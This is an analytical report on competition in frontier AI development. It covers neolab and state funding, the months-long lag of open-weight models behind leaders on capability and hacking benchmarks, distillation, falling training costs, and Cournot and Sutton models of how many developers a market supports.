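Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026) reports that he thinks returns from scaling current language models are diminishing and that he plans no products before superintelligence. The company had already raised $3 billion when Nvidia invested in it in July 2026. Nvidia did not disclose the amount, but an unnamed source put it at $5 billion, according to *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever’s AI startup, source says* (Seetharaman, 2026). Nvidia said the deal would let the company increase its compute tenfold.

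Flapping Airplanes wants to build models that learn from far less data. It raised $180 million in January 2026, when one of its founders, a 25-year-old doctoral student, had no plans to make money soon (Mint, *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors*). Nine months later it raised another $1 billion at a reported valuation of $6 billion (UA.News, *AI startup Flapping Airplanes raises $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation*). Discovery Loop, which Google's former chief scientist Jeff Dean co-founded in 2026, uses AI agents to improve its own models and infrastructure. It employs 43 people and has run over 5,000 automated improvement cycles (UA.News, *Startup co-founded by Google’s former chief scientist raises $1.2 billion*).

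Outsiders can't yet judge any of these methods. If one of them works, counts based on training compute will become much less useful. A developer that could get the same result from a tenth of the data would need a tenth of the compute for a model of a given size. A run like Grok 4's would then take 5 × 10^25 FLOP and cost around $70 million, which all seven neolabs in the table could afford. This would increase the number of followers more reliably than the number of leaders, because incumbents could use the same method with many more chips once they learned of it.

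### Who supplies the money and the chips

All seven neolabs have support from Nvidia, Google or Microsoft. Among the 119 companies Leonis examined, Nvidia was a shareholder in 34, more than any venture capital firm. Nvidia also promised Thinking Machines a gigawatt of its next-generation chips. Reflection signed contracts worth over $7 billion with SpaceX, which owns xAI, and with the cloud company Nebius, to use GB300 chips until 2029. Safe Superintelligence relied mainly on Google's chips until Nvidia invested in it.

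Google and Nvidia still profit when more organisations need chips, as they did when outsiders were replicating GPT-2, so a new organisation with a good team can usually find a sponsor.

A minority investor doesn't normally decide when a start-up releases a model, but a chip supplier has some leverage because a training run cannot continue without its chips. Verdict's *Nvidia to invest billions in Ilya Sutskever’s AI venture* reports that Nvidia invested in Safe Superintelligence after receiving unusual access to its closely guarded research. Nvidia wanted to know whether the research was worth backing, but the deal shows that a supplier can get this kind of access as part of an agreement over compute. Someone who wanted to enforce a release norm could ask for the same access.

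### Mistral and the Chinese developers

Mistral, which former DeepMind and Meta researchers founded in Paris in 2023, is the most established European entrant. The Dutch chip-machine maker ASML led its €1.7 billion funding round in September 2025, and Nvidia is also an investor. Leonis puts Mistral's annualised revenue at about $400 million, far more than most neolabs earn. Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, uses 41 billion parameters per token, the same number as Inkling. Mistral did not publish the number of training tokens, so the formula can't be used to estimate the model's training compute.

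The leading Chinese entrants have more varied origins than the neolabs. Two are start-ups founded in 2023, two are older, and one is a manufacturer of phones and cars. We can estimate their training runs with the same formula if the developers have published enough figures.

| Developer | Origin and money | A model and its training compute |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Founded in 2023 with money from the hedge fund High-Flyer | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, April 2026: 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
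| Moonshot | Founded in 2023, with Alibaba as a major investor | Kimi K2, July 2025: 3.0 × 10^24 |
| Z.ai | Grew out of Tsinghua University in 2019; private investors, state funds and a share sale | GLM-5, February 2026: 6.8 × 10^24 |
| MiniMax | Founded in 2021; Alibaba, Tencent and a share sale | All final runs in a year: about 2 × 10^25 |
| Xiaomi | Revenue from consumer electronics | MiMo-V2-Flash, December 2025: 2.4 × 10^24 |

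None of the four single models reaches 10^25 FLOP in pretraining. The figure for GLM-5 also casts some doubt on Epoch AI's June 2025 list, which puts two earlier Z.ai models above that threshold. Z.ai had not disclosed the size of those models, and it would be slightly odd if they had taken more compute than GLM-5, a much better model from 2026.

American export controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, and in January 2025 the United States put Z.ai on a trade blacklist. These restrictions give Chinese developers a strong reason to use computing power efficiently, and make them depend on the few domestic companies with large computing centres. Alibaba sells cloud computing, trains its own Qwen models and has invested in Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai, so its position in China resembles Google's and Nvidia's among the American neolabs.

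### State-backed models

Governments have paid to train models from scratch, though so far mostly on a modest scale. The Technology Innovation Institute, which belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B in September 2023. Training its 180 billion parameters on 3.5 trillion tokens took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a fifth of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. The institute rented the chips from Amazon. Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025. Training the larger version, with 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. They used a public supercomputer, which also runs on Nvidia chips.

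In August 2025 the South Korean government chose five teams, most of them from large companies, to compete to build national models with state support. It dropped two in January 2026. One was Naver, which had announced the first GPT-3-like model in 2021. Naver's new model processed images using weights from Alibaba's Qwen, and the government wanted a model that did not depend on foreign weights.

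State-controlled Saudi Aramco is an exception in scale, with a model trained on more than 10^25 FLOP. These projects suggest that a government can fairly easily pay for enough compute to pass a fixed threshold. They have not produced a model that competes with the best, but governments that want a national model for reasons of language or independence may not need one that does.

### How many entrants have come close

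Excluding xAI, two companies founded since the start of 2023, Mistral and Thinking Machines, have a model that outsiders estimate took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. Reflection may be a third. Two others have come near the frontier in capability: DeepSeek with R1 in January 2025, and Moonshot by passing GPT-5 Pro's old record on Epoch's index.

None of these companies clearly qualifies on both measures. Thinking Machines comes closest with Inkling, which it reported had matched Claude Opus 4.6 on Design Arena, where people compare web applications without knowing which model built them. But Inkling was well behind on harder tests of reasoning and programming.

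Older companies such as ByteDance, Huawei and Nvidia account for more of the entrants above 10^25 FLOP than neolabs do, because they could fund the training from their existing businesses. Counting only neolabs therefore exaggerates venture capital's share of the new competition and leaves out most of the developers that a norm about known capabilities would have to cover.

### What became of earlier entrants

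Inflection raised $1.3 billion in June 2023. Nine months later, Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and most of its staff, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept in June 2024. That August, Google rehired the two founders of Character.AI and licensed its technology, reportedly for $2.7 billion. All three start-ups survived but stopped competing to train large models. Character.AI, for example, turned to open models that others had trained.

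New investors rescued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, in 2024. It kept developing image and audio models but stopped developing large language models. Cohere raised $500 million in August 2025 and sells its own models to businesses. AI21 Labs was still releasing its Jamba models in 2025, though the Israeli press reported in December that Nvidia was negotiating to buy the company.

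Adding Mistral and seven Chinese start-ups brings the group to fourteen and gives a rough idea of how often entrants last. All fourteen had trained their own language models by the end of 2024.

| Position at the end of 2025 | Start-ups | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Still training language models from scratch | AI21 Labs, Cohere, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, StepFun, Z.ai | 8 |
| Lost their leaders to a larger company, which also licensed their technology | Adept, Character.AI, Inflection | 3 |
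| Gave up large language models or switched to adapting other developers' | 01.AI, Baichuan, Stability AI | 3 |

Five of the seven Chinese start-ups and three of the other seven kept going, a little over half in total. The true survival rate is probably lower, because these companies were prominent and obscure ones can stop without anybody noticing. The sample also provides little evidence about survival near the frontier, because only two of the eight that continued, Mistral and Z.ai, have a model that Epoch lists as above 10^25 FLOP.

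No large company had bought any of the fourteen outright by then. Purchases have become more common since. The German software company SAP bought Prior Labs in May 2026 and committed over €1 billion, according to NEA's *The AI Neolab Wild West*, but Prior Labs specialises in models for tables of data. A purchase of Reflection would affect the number of developers more. thezvi lists "Nvidia to buy Reflection" among the news of October 2026 but gives no details.

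The number of developers doesn't always fall when a larger company absorbs a start-up. Microsoft put Suleyman in charge of a new AI division. In August 2025 the division announced its own language model, MAI-1-preview, which it said was trained on about 15,000 H100 chips. Inflection had used 5,000 to train its last large model.

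## How far behind the leaders the followers are

In independent tests from 2026, the best open-weight models matched closed models that were between three and eight months older. Most of that variation comes from the choice of test. Even eight months is much shorter than the 23 months that passed before outsiders could get a model as good as GPT-3.

### Epoch AI's average

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model lagged the world's best model by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model released so far and found the last day on which the world's best model was not significantly better on its Capabilities Index. Epoch AI had earlier put the lag at three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

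Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6 points, slightly more than GPT-5 Pro, which had held the record until Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. Epoch counts the lag from the date GPT-5 Pro lost the record. If catching up means scoring higher, the lag on 20 April was five months. Counting from GPT-5 Pro's release in October would make it more than six.

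Epoch's headline figure also uses a looser test than this. Its researchers resampled the benchmark results many times, refitting the index each time, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the samples. A model can therefore pass while probably being worse. When they required a strictly higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six.

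The change from three months to four is too small to establish a trend. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model, and then it drops. An average over five months therefore depends a lot on the timing of a few releases.

The lag also varies widely between cases. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which compares models on unusual machine-learning problems, found that an open-weight model, Meta's largest Llama 3, took more than a year to match GPT-4. Epoch AI found that Chinese models, open or closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to fourteen. This average is longer than the open-weight lag partly because many of the best early open-weight models came from Meta, an American company.

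### One model, five lags

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and several groups compared it with older closed models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the lag in hacking ability at 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a wider range of abilities for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) measured the time since a closed model first scored at least as high on an index by the company Artificial Analysis.

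| Test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking benchmarks (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| Overall ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| Long simulated attacks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |

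AISI's short tasks test single skills, such as finding a flaw in a program. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks. In the long tests, a model has to break into a simulated company network and work through it by itself. One of these, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did noticeably worse there than on the short tasks, falling below Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that was not at the cyber frontier at release. AISI treats the long tests as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

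AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these results, and says the results do not predict how soon open-weight models will match the big jumps in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had shown a lag of 6 to 10 months, so the lag seemed to be shrinking. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of 6 to 7 months for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, on Epoch's index of cyber ability in October. The two organisations use different tests, and it isn't clear whether the cyber lag is growing or shrinking.

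A model half a year behind the leaders can still do damage. According to the same Epoch page, GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that the developers had published but not yet shipped to users.

### What benchmarks can miss

DeepSeek's own figures put V4-Pro about two months behind the leading American models. CAISI (2026) put it eight months behind, level with GPT-5. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw any results and included tests DeepSeek could not have practised on.

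CAISI combined the results with a method from educational testing. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

so a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI fitted these numbers to all the results together, with equal weight for each of five subjects, and converted abilities to a scale on which 400 points means ten times the odds of success. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If DeepSeek's model had an even chance at some task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

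| Benchmark | Could developers see the tasks? | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | Yes | 96% | 96% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Yes | 90% | 96% |
| Fixing software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | Yes | 74% | 81% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | Yes | 32% | 71% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | Hardly | 46% | 79% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | No | 44% | 78% |

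The pattern suggests that followers tune their models to public benchmarks, which Epoch also considers plausible. Tuning can't be the whole explanation, because the biggest gap in the table is on hacking challenges that anyone can look up. Both models also get nearly everything right on some public tests, such as competition mathematics, which hides the gap between them.

Small details of how a model is tested can change its score as much as several months of progress. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used the answer-format instructions that Z.ai recommends. Without them, the scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower.

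Measured by people's preferences, the lag was close to nothing. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI when the evaluator Arena compared them on web interfaces in July 2026. In Arena's general text ranking, K3 finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June.

Kimi K3 was well behind the strongest American models on long hacking tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the attack "The Last Ones", compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models had finished it in six and seven out of ten. K3 had therefore caught up if a capability is dated from its first success,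 but not if the attack has to work most of the time.

A model's low price can partly make up for its unreliability. In AISI's tests, one long run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so an attacker could try DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the same money. This helps only if failed attempts don't harm the attacker, and AISI's simulated networks have no defenders who might notice those attempts.

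The true lag may also be longer than the published estimates because they cover only models that outsiders can test, and the leading companies sometimes keep their strongest models to themselves.

### Why followers pay less

A developer that wants to match last year's best model has several advantages over the company that built it. Chips now do more work per dollar, and better algorithms and data reduce the computation needed to reach the same performance. Researchers publish their methods or take them to new employers. A follower can also start from someone else's open weights, or train on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation.

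Most of these advantages make an old capability cheaper for everyone, including the leader. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho asks which of them help followers more than leaders, since only those can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. He doubts that followers invent better algorithms faster, since leaders can afford more experiments and higher salaries. Some inventions also save proportionally more compute in larger runs, which favours leaders.

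Followers can catch up to some extent by copying leaders. A small academic team nearly reproduced DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public. After OpenAI showed with o1 that reasoning models worked, other developers had their own within months. Epoch estimates that training DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP and, very speculatively, that training o1 took 4 × 10^25. But leaders can copy too, especially from followers that publish their weights. A follower that learns of a new method on the day of release still needs perhaps three months for a training run, by which time the leader has made further progress.

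#### How much distillation contributes

Ho thinks distillation is the most convincing explanation of how followers keep up. His weak guess is that it lets them reach broadly similar capabilities with several times less compute, though not ten times less. The evidence is patchy:

- *DeepSeek's own experiment.* DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on answers from R1. On a mathematics benchmark, this had the same effect as increasing pretraining compute by more than a hundredfold. On graduate-level science questions, it was worth only a several-fold increase.
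- *Olmo 3.* This open model beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of the recipe, so six is an upper limit on what it contributed to the saving.
- *OpenAI's small models.* GPT-5-mini probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, yet people preferred the larger model's answers only about 56 per cent of the time. The small model does much worse on some benchmarks, particularly those that require factual knowledge.

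Distillation can also fail to transfer some abilities when the model being trained is too small. R1 scored 71.5 per cent on the science questions. The version that DeepSeek distilled into 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 per cent, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The smallest model still scored 83.9 per cent on the mathematics benchmark, so a follower that needs only one narrow skill can save much more than one that wants a generally capable model.

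Distillation does not need much data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to transfer much of R1's reasoning, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from its conversations with Claude. But a developer probably can't build a strong reasoning model from copied answers alone. It also needs the practice problems and computing power for reinforcement learning.

Outsiders can rarely prove that a particular model was distilled. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry thought Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but they did not prove it. Z.ai did not respond to Axios. GLM-5.2 came out less than eight weeks after GPT-5.5, so answers copied from GPT-5.5 could have helped only with the last stages of training.

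The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises the possibility that distillation explains why K3 is weak at hacking. If the public versions of American models refuse to write exploits, a follower trained on their outputs would have few good examples to copy.

#### What leaders have done about it

OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to train competing models. Since o1 in 2024, OpenAI has also hidden its models' full reasoning and shown users a summary, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Anthropic stopped serving companies under majority Chinese ownership in September 2025, but in February 2026 it said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had still used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude. It also said it had built systems to detect such traffic and was sharing what it learned with other developers.

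By July, American AI companies wanted Washington to regulate distillation by Chinese developers, according to Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026). This suggests that the companies' own measures were not enough. The surest way to prevent distillation is to sell the strongest model only to selected customers, or to nobody, but the developer then loses revenue.

### How fast a given capability gets cheaper

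If algorithms need *e* times less compute each year for the same result, and chips do *h* times more work per dollar, then a capability that costs C today will cost

C ÷ (e × h)^t

after *t* years. Take a model that costs $700 million to train, about the cost of Grok 4's operations under favourable assumptions. With a threefold gain in efficiency and a 1.35-fold gain in price-performance, the cost falls by a factor of 4.05 a year. Matching the model costs about $173 million after one year and $43 million after two.

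The efficiency figure is the uncertain part. Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image-recognition model had halved every 16 months. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) analysed over 200 evaluations of language models and found a halving every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. The table uses the same 1.35-fold hardware gain throughout.

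| Efficiency estimate | Gain per year | Cost after one year | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7-fold | $309 million | $136 million |
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 1.8-fold | $286 million | $117 million |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 2.8-fold | $183 million | $48 million |
| The example above | 3-fold | $173 million | $43 million |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5.3-fold | $98 million | $14 million |

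In his essay on DeepSeek, Dario Amodei guessed that costs fall about fourfold a year, apparently including the effect of cheaper hardware. That is almost the same rate as in the example.

Real models give a rough check. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train and scored 126 on the Capabilities Index. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months later, took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP and scored 133. The drop in compute alone implies a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency a year, and the true gain was larger because V3 was the better model.

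The same arithmetic suggests that general progress doesn't fully explain how quickly followers catch up. DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched GPT-5 after eight months with about a seventh of the compute, if Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is right. A threefold yearly efficiency gain would have reduced the compute needed by a factor of only about two in eight months. The remaining factor of about three is roughly what Ho would expect from distillation, though DeepSeek may also just have trained its model more efficiently than OpenAI did.

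### Wider access and a higher ceiling

The largest training runs are getting more expensive even as the cost of matching last year's models falls. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of better efficiency. The *access effect* is that more organisations can afford to train a model of a given quality. The *performance effect* is that every organisation, including the richest, gets a better model for the same money.

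In the worked example, a developer with $43 million can train the $700 million model two years later, which is the access effect. By then, a developer that spends $700 million again gets as much out of it as $11.5 billion would have bought at the start. If the leader's spending also grows 2.4-fold a year, as the cost of frontier runs did from 2016, its run two years later costs about $4 billion. The smaller developer's $43 million would then cover about a ninety-fourth of the cost of the leader's run, down from a sixteenth at the start, even though that developer could now train a model it could not train before.

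In this example, a follower whose budget stays the same therefore falls further behind in time as well, from about 15 months to 24. The measured lags haven't grown like that, so followers must have raised their spending too, or found ways to get more out of what leaders publish and sell.

It is uncertain whether the followers can keep pace. Epoch AI thinks the gap between American and Chinese developers is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because American companies are building enormous data centres while export controls restrict China's supply of chips. Tang Jie, who founded the Chinese developer Z.ai, has said that the gap may be widening.

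More compute keeps a leader ahead only where better performance is possible and useful. If an older model already solves a task reliably, a follower that can afford a model of that standard needs nothing better for that task. This applies to dangerous tasks too. Pilz, Heim and Brown want the biggest spenders, who will probably reach dangerous capabilities first, to test their models for new risks and share what they find. They also want governments to prepare for when those capabilities become widely available. AISI similarly describes the lag as a period in which defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare.

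### Cottier's predictions from 2022

At the end of 2022, Cottier made several predictions based on his study of GPT-3's imitators. Some of the predictions run until late 2027.

*A capable developer will keep spreading models on purpose.* Cottier gave this a 70 per cent probability over five years, counting a developer as capable if it could match the best language models within one year. Meta, his main candidate, took about 16 months to match GPT-4 with open weights, so on a strict reading the prediction failed for a few months in 2024. Since DeepSeek-R1, Chinese developers have comfortably met his standard on every estimate of the open-weight lag given above. The developers releasing open models have changed, though. Meta released Muse Spark through an API in April 2026, and Alibaba has shown signs of keeping more of its best models closed, while Baidu opened its models after R1. The prediction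 will probably come true, because it requires only one willing developer.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) would date the change later. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, they say that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, and that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are the open models that can really do many of the programming tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. But Cottier's definition mentions only language-modelling results, so R1 counts for his prediction.

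Cottier was 70 per cent confident that the three leading developers would be more closed on average than in 2022 in every year from 2023 until AI transforms society. So far he has been right about their best models. In 2022, Google and DeepMind described the size and training data of their largest language models in detail, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer do. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, but that model scored 9 points lower on Epoch's index than GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later. Google also publishes the weights of its smaller Gemma models. Far more people can use the leaders' best models than in 2022, because all three companies now sell access to them, but the companies disclose less about how they made them. The prediction can still fail, because it also covers future years.

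Cottier predicted that front-runners would stay more than two years ahead of other actors in the ability to produce the best model of a given time. He expected this gap to keep people with fewer resources frustrated and asking for open models, but he did not say who would be on which side of it. He was wrong by a wide margin about the best-funded followers, since DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are months behind. The prediction may still be right for universities and small companies, which can download a recent model but could not have trained it. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year, so these groups have much better access to advanced models than they did with GPT-3.

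Cottier also thought it more likely than not that this deliberate spreading would weaken substantially after the five years, because either the front-runners would be too far ahead for anyone to replicate their models, or the developers that had been publishing weights would decide that it had become too dangerous. Nobody can check this prediction before 2028. The measured lags give little sign that replication is becoming impossible, so whether the prediction comes true depends mainly on whether a few developers, most of them Chinese, publish the weights of their next models.

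## Economic models of how many developers can survive

A follower can catch up within months, but to stay in business it must also earn enough to pay for its next model. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, and serving one more customer costs little by comparison. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept an estimated 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to serve its customers, according to Tom's Hardware. A developer with twice as many customers can therefore spread its training costs over roughly twice as much revenue. These economies of scale limit how many developers a market can support.

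### The free-entry model

The simplest calculation builds on a model by the nineteenth-century French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot. Identical firms sell the same product, and each decides how much to produce. The price p falls as their total output Q rises, so that p = a − bQ. Each unit costs c to produce, and each firm also pays a fixed cost F, which here is the cost of developing a model. A firm that produces q units makes

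profit = (a − bQ − c) × q − F

Each firm chooses the q that maximises its profit, taking the output of the others as given. With n firms, this comes to q = (a − c) ÷ (b(n + 1)), and the price settles at (a − c) ÷ (n + 1) above the cost of a unit. Multiplying the two gives what each firm earns before it pays its fixed cost:

S ÷ (n + 1)², where S = (a − c)² ÷ b

S measures the size of the market in dollars. New firms enter as long as these earnings cover F, so entry stops near

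n = √(S ÷ F) − 1

| Market size S | Fixed cost F | Number of firms |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $1 billion | 9 |
| $100 billion | $4 billion | 4 |
| $400 billion | $4 billion | 9 |

In the first row, each of the nine firms earns $1 billion, which just covers its fixed cost. A tenth firm would reduce each firm's earnings to $0.83 billion, so all ten would lose money. The number of firms grows more slowly than the market because each newcomer takes customers from the others and pushes down the price.

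The third row has nine firms again because the market and the fixed cost both quadrupled. So the number of developers depends on whether revenue or training costs grow faster. Failed training runs add to the fixed cost, and Anthropic warns investors that any run may fail, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If half of all runs failed, the fixed cost of a usable model would double, and the market in the first row would support six firms instead of nine.

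Fiercer competition leaves room for fewer firms. If developers sold identical models and competed only on price, two would be enough to push the price down to the cost of serving customers. Neither could then recover its training costs, so the second would do better not to enter.

### A rough calculation for AI

The formula is hard to apply because S is not the same as revenue. In a variant where customers spend the same total whatever the price, S is the industry's revenue and the number of firms is √(S ÷ F).

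In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and its own use of its models. At an annual rate, those figures are $32.6 billion and $11.9 billion. The size of the market is uncertain, so the table uses two possible market shares for Anthropic. It also shows the result if the only cost counted is one final training run a year, at the $700 million that a run like Grok 4's might cost.

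| Fixed cost per developer | If Anthropic has half the market | If Anthropic has a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| $11.9 billion, including research | 2.3 firms | 3.3 firms |
| $0.7 billion, final run only | 9.7 firms | 13.6 firms |

The expected number of frontier developers is thus about ten or more if only final training runs are counted, but two or three if research is included. Three companies have held the capability record since GPT-4. This matches the lower estimate partly by luck, because the variant assumes identical firms that cover their costs from sales, while investors currently fund several developers. Including researchers' salaries would also raise the fixed cost and lower the expected number of developers.

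By the same formula, the market could support many more followers. Matsuoka, whose scenario analysis gave the $1.5 billion estimate for a frontier run, expects the cost of matching the previous frontier, starting from someone else's open weights, to fall towards $5 million by 2030. At that cost, customers spending $1 billion a year could support 14 developers.

### When firms choose their fixed costs

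The free-entry model assumes that technology determines F. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton pointed out that firms often choose F themselves, by spending more on research or advertising to make customers prefer their product. This spending brings in more revenue in a larger market, so firms spend more as the market grows, and rivals have to keep up or lose customers.

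Suppose that staying competitive costs each firm a fixed share k of the market, so that F = k × S. The free-entry formula becomes

n = √(1 ÷ k) − 1

and the size of the market drops out. If k is 1 per cent, nine firms survive, whether customers spend a billion dollars or a trillion. If k is 4 per cent, four do.

Sutton tested the idea on 20 food and drink industries in six countries. In industries with little advertising, such as salt and sugar, large markets could be much less concentrated than small ones. In heavily advertised industries, such as soup and breakfast cereals, even large markets stayed concentrated.

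Higher spending has this effect only if it wins customers from the whole market. Sutton's *Technology and Market Structure* (1998) discusses flowmeters, which measure the flow of liquids and gases. Their makers spend a lot on research, but different designs suit different uses, so no company can take over the market by outspending the others on one design. With general-purpose AI models, by contrast, an improvement in reasoning can attract programmers, lawyers and scientists at once. If customers came to prefer specialised models, more developers could survive.

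### Which model fits

The simple model works fairly well for followers. The cost of matching a given capability falls by perhaps a factor of four a year, and the number of developers that can match it grows. Sutton's model seems more accurate for leaders, though the evidence is mixed. The best available evidence is Anthropic's accounts, as compiled by Tom's Hardware.

| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
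|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | 14-fold |
| All computing | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8-fold |
| Computing for training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | 4.9-fold |

The computing in the third row fell from just over 100 per cent of Anthropic's revenue to 36 per cent. If Anthropic had to spend a constant share of its revenue on research to stay competitive, the first and third rows would have grown equally fast. Taken alone, the fall suggests that revenue is growing faster than the research spending needed to compete, and that the market has room for more developers. But some of Anthropic's growth may have come at the expense of its rivals, in which case the whole market grew less than 14-fold.

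Anthropic also buys most of its computing power 12 to 18 months ahead, so its spending lags behind a jump in revenue. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue grew by 47 per cent in the third quarter of 2026 over the previous quarter, to $17 billion, but Anthropic's adjusted operating margin fell from 19 to 15 per cent, so the costs included in that margin must have risen by about 54 per cent. One reason was $5.0 billion of computing power that Anthropic rented at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long contracts, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

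Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases came to $900.9 billion by November, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, according to a Reuters report that Observer cites, not in a single year as The Korea Times reported. If two-thirds of the $70.7 billion goes to training, research and internal use, as in early 2026, that computing will cost about $47 billion, four times the earlier annual rate.

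Anthropic is raising its fixed costs after its revenue has grown, as we would expect from Sutton's argument. It also tells investors that its success depends largely on continuing to build the most capable models. The argument would look weaker if leading developers' revenue kept growing through 2027 while the share they spent on research kept falling. If that happened and the number of leading developers still didn't grow, the cause would have to be some other obstacle, such as a shortage of chips or experienced staff.

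### The case for concentration

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can supply everyone more cheaply than several could. They pointed to economies of scale and also of scope, since adapting one model to plan holidays and to find errors in code costs less than training a separate model for each. From society's point of view, companies that train similar models duplicate an enormous expense, but a single supplier could charge too much.

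Newcomers also need things that are in short supply:

- *Data.* Large technology companies hold private emails, documents and videos that nobody else can train on.
- *Computing power.* Vipra and Korinek thought the cost of reaching the level of 2023's models would not keep entrants out for long. They expected the real barrier to be the cost of building something better.
- *Talent.* People who can build frontier models mostly work for the leaders already, and a newcomer has to pay extra to lure them away. Many more engineers can build a model somewhat behind the frontier.

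Cloud companies own much of the computing power and data, so developers have reason to ally with them. Microsoft had already invested in OpenAI and Google in Anthropic. Vipra and Korinek expected one or a few leading developers, with intense competition among those behind them.

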